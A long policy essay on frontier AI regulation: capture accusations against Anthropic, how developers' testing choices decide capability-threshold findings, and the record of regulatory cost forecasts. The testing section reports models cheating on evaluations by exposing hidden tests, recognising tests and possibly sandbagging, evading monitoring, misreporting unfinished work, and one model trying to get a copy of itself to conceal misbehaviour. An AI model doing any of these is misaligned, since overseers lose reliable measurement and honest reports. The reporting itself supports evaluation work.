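Amodei replied to the capture charge on X, writing that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million, and the testing Anthropic has advocated is more rigorous for frontier models than for those behind them. He added that restraining the best models while others catch up hurts the frontier companies' business. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he went further in November, outlining legislation that included a possible wait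 of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also contradicts Sacks outright on liability. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability.

The text of a bill would show who is right about that, and an early draft leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had turned its published ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and that the draft did not contain everything it wanted. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable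 and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the draft a very bad sign, even as an opening offer to Congress. These critics feared that the rules would be too weak, while Sacks feared that they would be too strict, but a single law could justify both fears by burdening small companies with paperwork while requiring little of the leading ones.

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture would gain support if the costs of a rule fell mainly on companies other than those that had pressed for it. SB 53's exemption for smaller developers is evidence against the charge. But Amodei also supports testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, once they come near the frontier, so a challenger escapes the tests only while it stays behind. This is the right policy if the threshold tracks danger, because a dangerous model is no safer for coming from a small company, but it is also what an incumbent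 would want. One way to tell whether the threshold tracks danger or protects incumbents is to ask weapons and security specialists with no stake in the companies where they would put it. Another is to offer the leading companies a version of the law that removes the parts that suit them, such as the antitrust exemption, and uses public money to pay for small developers' tests. If the companies stopped supporting it, Sacks would have a good point.

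The best evidence for Amodei's claim that outside checks bind the companies would be a case in which a check made Anthropic give up something it wanted. He says the company has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which is a real sacrifice, but Anthropic chose and measured the delay itself. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he has also promised that the company will not remove evaluators' findings merely because they are unfavourable. A published finding that embarrassed Anthropic and made it change a release would therefore count strongly in his favour. A few years of favourable reports would prove little, because they would be as consistent with a captured evaluator as with a careful company. Mowshowitz expects that companies could game mandatory risk reports if they wanted to, and points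 out that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and another of its own.

Amodei's sincerity matters less than either side seems to think, though much of the argument has been about it. Wei and colleagues' definition doesn't mention motives. Carpenter and Moss require intent to steer the rule, which Anthropic openly has, and a sincere company can still steer a rule in the wrong direction. Karpf, who wants regulation, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry police itself.

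At the end of November there was still no federal capability threshold. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans and might move once Democrats took control of Congress in January. Capture can also result in no rule at all, which is the outcome that most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared. If officials left frontier models alone because they believed that regulation would give China the lead, they made a policy judgement that voters can reject. It would look like capture if the officials' own specialists had recommended a threshold and the officials dropped it after companies or investors objected. Wei and colleagues noted that companies sometimes make accusations of capture that serve their own interests, and cited a study of Boston, where the charge helped to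 legitimise the deregulation of ride-hailing.

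## How developers' choices in testing decide whether a model falls below a threshold

No federal threshold is in force, so American developers judge for themselves whether their models have crossed the capability thresholds in their own policies. A finding that a model is below a threshold depends on a series of choices about how to run the test, most of which have no single right answer. Even a developer acting in good faith has to make these choices, and slightly different ones can put the same model above the threshold.

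| Choice | How it can move the result |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Tasks that are too easy, or unlike the real danger, say little either way |
| Model version | An early version may be weaker or stronger than the one on sale |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal can look like inability |
| Tools and time | More of either usually raises the score |
| Number of attempts | The best of many attempts beats the average |
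| Elicitation effort | Better prompts or extra training can bring out hidden ability |
| Human baseline | Stronger experts, or more time for them, make the model look weaker |
| Pass mark | A small shift can turn a pass into a fail |
| Treatment of cheating | Counting it as success or failure can change the estimate many times over |
| Publication | Outsiders can dispute only what they can see |

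### Tasks, versions and safeguards

Developers publish a system card describing a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes its tests for chemical and biological weapons and uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

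Anthropic tests for CB-2 by measuring skills that building a new weapon would require, since no one would have a team build one as a test. In one task, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplies RNA sequences, each with a score from a laboratory measurement. The model must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score highly. Dyno has never published the data, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Anthropic calls the task a necessary but insufficient sign that a model can design new biological sequences, so a poor result is reassuring but a good one doesn't settle whether the model has that ability.

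Developers save many versions of a model during training and choose which to test. The experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5 used an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic expected that version to perform broadly like the final model but did not directly compare the two. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the highest score among several versions on each automated biology test, which guards against judging the model by an unusually weak version.

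Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, which anyone can buy, has filters that block sensitive requests about biology and cyber security, and Anthropic's apps then pass those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. That is a fair measure of what an ordinary customer can do, but a thief who copied the model would have Mythos 5, so a capability threshold needs a test with the safeguards off. Even then, the version without refusal training considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of the harmful biology tasks, although Anthropic thinks this made no significant difference to its conclusions.

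### Effort

In the RNA task, each model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, a million tokens (fragments of text) and eight attempts. Anthropic also ran a second version with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, and Mythos 5 did better on nearly every measure in that version. The second version is closer to the conditions a patient attacker would have. But Anthropic compared the models with people only in the first version, because the people who had taken the test had two to three hours and no earlier reports to learn from.

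The number of attempts matters because models' abilities are often unreliable. Suppose a model succeeds at a cyber attack once in every twenty attempts on average. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure. Twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give more than 99%. Whether the best attempt or the average one matters depends on how easily an attacker can retry and recognize a success. A criminal attacking software may be able to do both easily, but someone with eight designs for a pathogen needs a laboratory to find out which ones work, if any.

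One of Anthropic's own tests, which measures how far a model can speed up the training of a small language model, gives an idea of how much elicitation can affect a result. Opus 4.8 sped up training by an average of 33 times, against 51 for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after a single round of further improvements and judged the result sufficient, though its strongest attempts came close to Opus 4.7's strongest. The average understated an ability that the model had but did not use consistently, and a prompt telling it to keep going might have closed some of the gap.

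In the other case, which tested whether a model can evade monitoring, Mythos 5 scored below the previous model, Mythos Preview. When testers optimised the prompts automatically, or trained Mythos 5 further on successful attempts, its performance approached Mythos Preview's. But Mythos Preview had not received the same extra help, so the results still aren't directly comparable. Testers can measure how much extra effort improves performance, but not how much ability remains undetected when they stop.

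Ordinary mistakes can matter as much as effort. Anthropic had been running the training speed-up test on whatever type of processor a virtual machine was assigned. When it standardized the hardware and reran the test in June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose by 59%, from a 22-fold speed-up to a 36-fold one. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 2.99 to 3.95, just under the 4 that Anthropic treats as equal to four to eight hours of human work. Nobody could have spotted the error from the published scores, and it became known because Anthropic found and reported it.

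### Baselines and pass marks

For the RNA task, the human baseline is 57 people whom Dyno considers the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology. A model passes Anthropic's first mark if its average beats three-quarters of these people, and the second if its average beats the best of them. Mythos 5 passed the first. One of its eight attempts produced a better design than any person had, so it would also have passed the second mark on design if Anthropic had counted its best attempt instead of its average. Other baselines are smaller. In a trial on new chemical agents, only three chemists worked with the internet alone, while seven worked with the model.

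When a model scores close to a threshold, which side it falls on can mean little. On a long virology task, Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77, although two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers, which left out small steps that the grading scheme rewards, and did not believe that the model was less able. Opus 5 then scored 0.802. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 the stronger model in this field, even though only Opus 5 scored above the threshold.

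### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human would need, not how long the model runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

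Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 30-hour task, solves it honestly four times, cheats four times and fails twice. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating. The task is beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
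|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | None given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead of both. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

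None of these rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have done the work honestly, while counting it as success overstates the ability of a model that could only have done it by cheating. The right rule also depends on the threshold. For a threshold on automated research, extracting the answer is little evidence that the model can do research. For a cyber threshold, breaking into a protected part of the test environment is evidence of the ability being tested, so scoring it as a failure would make no sense. As METR pointed out, the prompts and the wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats, so the choice of rule is linked to elicitation.

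Even so, METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable judgement, but part of the evidence for it came from the developer. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.

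### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators usually check whether a model suspects a test by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned this suspicion less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But according to Anthropic's card for the model, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this had not yet distorted the results much, and he predicted that later Opus models would get better at spotting tests and mention it less.

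Anthropic recorded more written-out test awareness in Mythos 5 than before, along with more reasoning about how a grader would mark the work. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment.

A model that is aware it is being tested might behave better than usual, hiding a tendency to deceive or break rules, or it might deliberately perform worse, hiding an ability. Deliberate underperformance matters more for a capability threshold, but the evidence for it in these models is much thinner. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5 in internal use caught no deliberate underperformance in tests. The nearest thing was the occasional reluctance on harmful biology tasks. Monitoring can miss things, however. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour because the model was so open about it and OpenAI had noticed. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR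 would worry that it had learned to escape detection.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* holds that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem. Such access probably can't solve it completely, but it does allow some checks. Anthropic can alter the model's internal workings or train it further so that it treats a test as real, and then see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic cited the results of such checks as one reason for thinking that test awareness was unlikely to have undermined its assessment of Mythos 5's behaviour. A tester who can only send the model questions and read its answers can't run these checks.

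A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only if training has not taught the model to disguise it. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the reasoning. Anthropic disclosed that technical errors had put such pressure on Mythos 5's reasoning in a small fraction of its training, as had happened with some earlier models.

### Anthropic's findings on new weapons

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this a "much less clear" judgement than for its earlier models. The strongest evidence that it had reached CB-2 came from an exercise in which six PhD biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Independent graders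 estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

A trial with six teams can't prove much. If the model made the two groups equal, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. If specialists were still better, this would happen less often. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model can replace scarce expertise, which is the capability CB-2 describes.

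Anthropic weighed this against the model's weak record at producing new ideas and its poor strategic judgement. The model rarely went usefully beyond published work, and it carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic also gave less weight to the impressive test results because AI tends to do worse in real settings than in tests, and because getting the best scientific work out of a model takes expertise in both the science and the model. CB-2 concerns a well-funded team, which could hire the same kind of experts who took part in the exercise, so the argument about expertise is less persuasive here than it would be for an untrained person acting alone.

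Outside companies did part of this work. The consultancy Deloitte ran a panel of biological defence specialists, whose conclusions were consistent with Anthropic's own, and Dyno graded the RNA task. Readers of the card can compare the scores with the marks but can't examine the teams' plans, and nobody has tested in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. Anthropic acknowledges that this limits its assessment.

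The finding on Opus 5 rests partly on the one for Mythos 5. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on several of the automated biology tests, but Anthropic judged it the weaker model based on additional experiments. These gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind one muscle-regulating protein but not a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another, where it produced no output for the last eight hours. It kept getting stuck checking its own work.

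Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run these experiments at scale. Three runs is a small sample, and the model might have done better if a supervisor had told it to stop checking. Anthropic also skipped the exercises with human participants for Opus 5 because it believed the model was no more capable than Mythos 5. Those exercises had produced the strongest warning about Mythos 5 and would have been a good way to test that belief.

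### Anthropic's findings on AI research

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, which Anthropic takes to mean a sustained doubling of its pace because of AI. The company used to rule this out with a set of research tasks, since a model that failed them could hardly automate research. Mythos 5 beats the top human marks on all but one. Anthropic still publishes the scores but no longer relies on them to judge whether a model reaches the threshold. The reasoning is sound, because passing such tasks does not prove that a model can do research. But what replaced the tasks is harder for outsiders to check.

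The main replacement is Anthropic's own experience of using the model. To illustrate it, staff had Claude pick out the problems in 886 day-to-day uses. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. Staff also asked Claude whether a competent employee would have made the same mistake. Anthropic's engineers surely make some of these mistakes too, and counting how often would have given a better baseline. It is still very plausible that a model with these faults can't replace the whole research staff. But a model could fail that demanding test and speed up research a great deal.

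For the second part of the threshold, Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into one number and checks whether it is rising faster than before. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, reports that the recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on the date at which the analyst splits the series. Most of that range is above a doubling. Anthropic answered that it could trace the gains to human research and that a large rise in staff productivity does not produce an equal rise in progress. Mythos 5 then landed above the old trend line by about as much as Mythos Preview had, which Anthropic took to show a single jump and not a growing acceleration. That is a fair reading of two models, but a third or fourth would test it better. The attribution to human research matters more, and outsiders have little means of checking it because Anthropic,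 for competitive reasons, does not publish most of its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work.

Before Mythos 5 was released, METR tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR thought that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on the model's ability, and METR again relied in part on information from the developer. It wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information. The passage that Anthropic reprinted includes all of this, but the summary at the front of the card mentions only that METR's testing was consistent with the company's conclusion. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that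 Anthropic shared an unpublished supplement for that review. The supplement included an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. Other readers had to judge the report without it.

### The developers' reply

Developers can fairly answer that somebody has to make these choices and that they know the model best. Hundreds of employees using a model every day will notice weaknesses that a two-hour test misses. METR's requests for more information from developers also support the claim that developers know more than outside testers.

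Developers can also say that they often treat a threshold as reached when they are unsure. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 passes CB-1, but applies the CB-1 protections anyway, as it did for Opus 5. This is sensible, and it makes the exact result of a CB-1 test much less important. It also takes fairly little extra work, because Anthropic already had those protections in place for earlier models. Treating a model as above CB-2 would be a harder test of the policy. Anthropic did not do this with Mythos 5, but it did add new filters to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biological research. It left its security against theft unchanged, and conceded that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing it.

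That admission is one of several that developers made against their own interest, which suggests they were not set on hiding bad news. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it corrected scores that had made its earlier models look weaker than they were. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that its uncertainty had grown after incidents in cyber evaluations. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including a model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

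Candour of this kind is good evidence that a developer isn't lying about what it found, but weaker evidence that the threshold is in the right place, because the same people chose the tests, ran them and decided which results counted after seeing them. Drug regulators expect companies to decide how they will measure a trial's success before it begins. Anthropic could similarly publish, before testing its next frontier model, which results would put that model over CB-2.

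## Industry claims about compliance costs and infeasible safeguards

A government that sets its own threshold has to weigh safety against cost, and the companies hold most of the figures it needs. Suppose a lower cyber threshold would prevent an expected $300 million of damage a year. If developers say the extra safeguards would cost $500 million a year, a regulator that weighs risk against cost will leave the threshold where it is. If the true cost is $125 million, the public loses a net benefit of $175 million a year, and the error goes undiscovered because the safeguards are never built.

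Companies that oppose a rule have a reason to overstate its cost, but they can also overestimate it in good faith. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, point out that a company asked what a rule will cost may price the equipment already on sale. It has little reason to pay engineers to find something cheaper until the rule is final.

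Some companies have reason to understate compliance costs. DuPont held patents on substitutes for ozone-damaging refrigerants and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to take business from its rivals. An AI developer that has already built expensive filters could likewise understate what they would cost a competitor.

Regulators also have reasons to misestimate compliance costs. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) collects economists' explanations for these errors. An agency may choose optimistic assumptions to make its rule look worthwhile, or pessimistic ones so that the rule survives a court challenge.

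### How past forecasts turned out

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) is the best-known comparison of forecast and actual costs. It covers 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace hazards. Agencies overestimated total cost for 14 of the rules and underestimated it for three. The working paper version, which covered 25 of the rules, counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost came within 25% of it.

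For rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs came in below forecast partly because companies removed less pollution than the agencies had expected, so the public often got less protection for the lower cost. Similarly, if an AI regulator expects ten models to cross a threshold and only four do, total costs will be far below the forecast even if the safeguards for each model cost exactly what the developers said.

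The table lists five of the rules. Most of the actual figures come from *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

| Rule | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Control proved easier than the consultant assumed |
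| Cotton dust, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills modernised to meet foreign competition |
| Lead in secondary smelters, 1978 | $150 million of equipment | At most $20 million | Most smelters never met the limit |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $24 million a year | Slightly more | Hospitals did more than the rule required |
| Sulphur dioxide, first phase, 1990 | $450–860 million a year | $726–832 million a year | Little difference |

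Unexpected technology explains many of the overestimates, but Harrington and colleagues give other reasons. Agencies often soften a rule at the last minute without recalculating its cost. They also depend on the industry, directly or indirectly, for most of their cost data, and the contractors who prepare the estimates often hire former employees of the industry. Companies complain when an agency's figure is too low, but nobody has the same incentive to report one that is too high. An agency's estimates can therefore be too high even if nobody has lied to it.

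These counts cover only agencies' forecasts, because Harrington and colleagues deliberately left out industry's. The evidence on industry forecasts is thinner, but it suggests they are less accurate. In 1980 the consultancy Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett found that industry had overestimated the capital cost of pollution control by somewhat more than the EPA had. In 1994 the car industry estimated that California's low-emission vehicles would cost an extra $788 each, while the state's regulators estimated $114. A 1998 survey by the regulators found that the extra cost was $83.

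The best-known case of industry overestimating compliance costs is less extreme than its reputation suggests. Before the 1990 law that required American power stations to hold permits for sulphur dioxide emissions, industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton. Permits later sold for $150 or less, and people still quote that tenfold gap. A fairer comparison is a forecast price of about $250 against an actual price of about $125, and the total cost of the first phase fell within the forecast range.

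### Vinyl chloride

By the end of 1973, three men who had worked at B. F. Goodrich's plastics plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer that affects no more than 20 or 30 Americans a year. The plant's doctor noticed the pattern and told the company, then the government. The cause was vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC. OSHA, which had allowed 500 parts per million in workplace air, cut the limit to 50 in an emergency order in April 1974, proposed "no detectable level" in May, and settled on 1 part per million in October.

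In 1974, the chemical industry said it could not meet strict limits on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride. The Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects such predictions, quotes the Manufacturing Chemists' Association in March calling any limit below 50 parts per million "uneconomic and all but impossible to meet". In July, a representative of Hooker Chemical testified that the company could not keep its plants running under the proposed rule and predicted at least 50,000 job losses. OSHA's technical consultant also thought 1 part per million was infeasible, and put the cost at about $1 billion.

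Dow Chemical's earlier conduct might have made officials more suspicious. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975), Dow lowered the allowable level in its own plants to 50 parts per million in 1961, after its scientists found liver damage in rabbits. Dow recommended that other manufacturers do the same, but none did. The industry was therefore describing 50 parts per million as the practical limit 13 years after Dow had adopted it.

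The vinyl chloride industry had also been slow to share what it knew about the danger. In January 1973, European producers told American ones in confidence that the chemical caused cancer in rats at 250 parts per million. The Americans waited six months to tell the government's workplace health institute.

The manufacturers sued, telling the court that they could not get below 2 to 5 parts per million when making the gas, or below 10 to 15 when making PVC. In January 1975 the court upheld the rule, and retired Supreme Court Justice Tom Clark wrote that the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". The *Environmental Law Reporter* found the medical evidence ample but criticized how little attention the court had paid to feasibility. That criticism was reasonable at the time; OSHA had admitted that it could not yet judge feasibility objectively, because the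 industry had not tried all the available controls.

Within 18 months the main industries had fully complied, at about a quarter of the forecast cost. They mostly used methods that people had discussed beforehand, such as fixing leaks, improving ventilation and automating the process. The main surprise was a new method for stripping the gas out of the finished resin, which came on the market within a year. Costs rose and the industry lost some capacity, but not much.

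OSHA expected secondary lead smelters, which recycle old batteries, to meet its 1978 lead limit by rebuilding their plants around new technology. The one American smelter that used the most promising new process went bankrupt, and the other technology OSHA was counting on was still "on the horizon" in the 1990s. Smelters relied mainly on respirators and better hygiene, and in 1994 most of them still exceeded the old limit, which was four times as high. The industry spent less than it had predicted because it had not done most of the work, so the low spending doesn't show that its prediction was exaggerated.

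A regulator needs to know which of these cases an AI safeguard resembles. Filters that catch requests for help with weapons look more like vinyl chloride, because several companies already run them. Protection against theft by a determined state may be more like lead, because Anthropic admits that it lacks this protection and nobody has shown that a company can achieve it while training and selling models at the present pace.

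### How much weight the record can bear

Harrington and colleagues asked more than 50 experts for examples and found only 25 rules with usable records. Several rules that experts had recommended as clear cases of overestimation or underestimation had no detailed record. Eight of the 25 used market incentives such as tradable permits, though such rules are a tiny share of all regulation, and agencies had overestimated costs for seven of the eight. The researchers worried that they had picked rules especially prone to overestimation.

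Later reviews also had limited evidence on compliance costs. Fraas and colleagues, two of whom worked at the EPA, note that a 2005 government review of 18 EPA rules took 13 of them from a single unpublished study and nine from Harrington and colleagues. Their own review covers 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways than the agency had forecast, but only a few of the studies provided evidence on total cost. Reviewing its own record, the EPA (2014) reported that a "paucity" of cost information often limited the work.

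AGC's *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012), from an association of building contractors, disputed the EPA's interim findings on its own cost estimates and said that the agency consistently underestimates costs. A trade association is not neutral, but it may be counting costs that agencies leave out, since official estimates rarely include disrupted production, managers' time or innovations that never happen.

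There is also a statistical reason why a list of overestimates does not prove bias. Suppose nine rules in ten will cost $50 million and the tenth will cost $550 million, and nobody can tell in advance which is which. The unbiased forecast for each rule is the average, $100 million, which will be too high nine times out of ten even though the total is exactly right. If only one rule in a hundred were expensive, a random sample of 28 would include no expensive rules about three times in four.

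Regulators' estimates of benefits can also be wrong. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* reports that, in case studies by Resources for the Future, regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 out of 22 rules or requirements by at least 25%. This finding suits Cato's libertarian views, but the point is fair. A regulator that discounts the industry's cost estimates should be equally skeptical of its own estimate of the harm it will prevent.

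The record of past compliance cost estimates is a good reason to ask how an AI company arrived at its figure, but it doesn't justify assuming that the true cost is a quarter of that figure. Studies of those estimates mostly cover direct spending on equipment and operations. They hardly measure delay or losing ground to competitors, which are frontier developers' main complaints.

### The €31 billion estimate

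*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) predicted that the EU's draft AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Benjamin Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry American think tank. His figures drew on a study that CEPS, a Brussels research institute, and two partners had carried out for the European Commission. In September 2021, the researchers replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that he had misused their work.

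A CEPS study estimated that complying with the EU's AI Act would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk AI system if its maker met none of the requirements already. CEPS thinks Mueller probably reached the €31 billion figure by applying the 17% to all AI investment. But the Act's main duties cover only high-risk uses, such as software that decides who gets into a school, and the study assumed that these made up 10% of systems. That correction alone would reduce Mueller's figure to about €3 billion. It would fall further because many companies already do part of what the Act requires, such as checking that their systems are accurate.

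Mueller defended his figure in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), saying that it included the cost of a quality management system, the documented procedures that a maker of high-risk AI must have. Commission staff said they had left this cost out because most companies making AI already have such a system. Mueller's point is fair for start-ups, since CEPS itself put the cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. But it doesn't justify his total, which on CEPS's reading is correct only if close to 100% of AI systems count as high-risk. Mueller also said that the debate depended on that share.

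The short analysis *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* comments on Mueller's report and also criticises the Commission's figures. CEPS accepted that researchers could reasonably challenge its 10% assumption. Still, the two estimates differ mainly because of a multiplication that anyone could check, so this dispute is easier to settle than most. CEPS could correct the error because it had done the original study and published its method. If the 17% had come from a developer's confidential accounts, Mueller's mistake might have gone unnoticed.

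The number remained in use after the rebuttal. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* uses it in the headline and presents the industry's case for postponing the Act. In January 2026, Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, a commentary on American state laws, gave "approximately 17 percent" as an industry estimate of the overhead that compliance adds to AI systems. That percentage matches the Brussels figure, although it may have a different source and is applied to different laws.

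### The case for delay in Europe

In the Parliament Magazine, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year. Mueller's total, after CEPS's correction, is about €0.6 billion a year. The association says that Europe has passed nearly 40 technology laws in six years, some of which overlap or clash, and that its members' compliance costs have risen by 13%. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for the high-risk rules to be suspended, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*.

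A stronger argument for delay, which had little to do with the total cost, was that European standards bodies were late in finishing the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. Without those standards, companies couldn't comply efficiently. The EU accepted the case for more time. Its Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

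The delay also makes the forecasts harder to test. Harrington and colleagues point out that when protests postpone a rule, companies use the time to find cheaper ways to comply, which makes the original estimate look exaggerated. If complying with the AI Act turns out cheaper than DIGITALEUROPE says, the extra time may be part of the reason. This does not directly concern capability thresholds, because the Omnibus delayed duties on particular uses of AI, and the Act deals with the most capable general-purpose models separately.

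### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 came closer to a capability threshold. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan for these models, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Advocates of open-source AI said the shutdown requirement was impossible to meet, because nobody can switch off copies running on other people's computers.

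The open-source objection was right about the early text, and legislators fixed the problem by limiting the duty to models the developer controls. Many claims of infeasibility may likewise apply only to a particular draft and be resolved by rewording it. A regulator should therefore identify which words make a duty impossible before dropping it.

After winning amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs and that compliance looked feasible for a company like itself. This undercuts the claim that frontier developers could not comply, though compliance would cost less for a company that already had a safety policy. Newsom vetoed the bill. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the industry association CCIA, summarises his concerns as too broad a text and too little attention to risk.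 Neither concern is a finding about cost, and both sides argued largely without figures.

The laws that followed SB 1047 are lighter. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois statutes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and as holding developers to existing safety commitments. Holding a company to an existing commitment should add little cost unless the company was planning to drop it. Developers have stayed in California under SB 53, but this does not show what they would have done under SB 1047.

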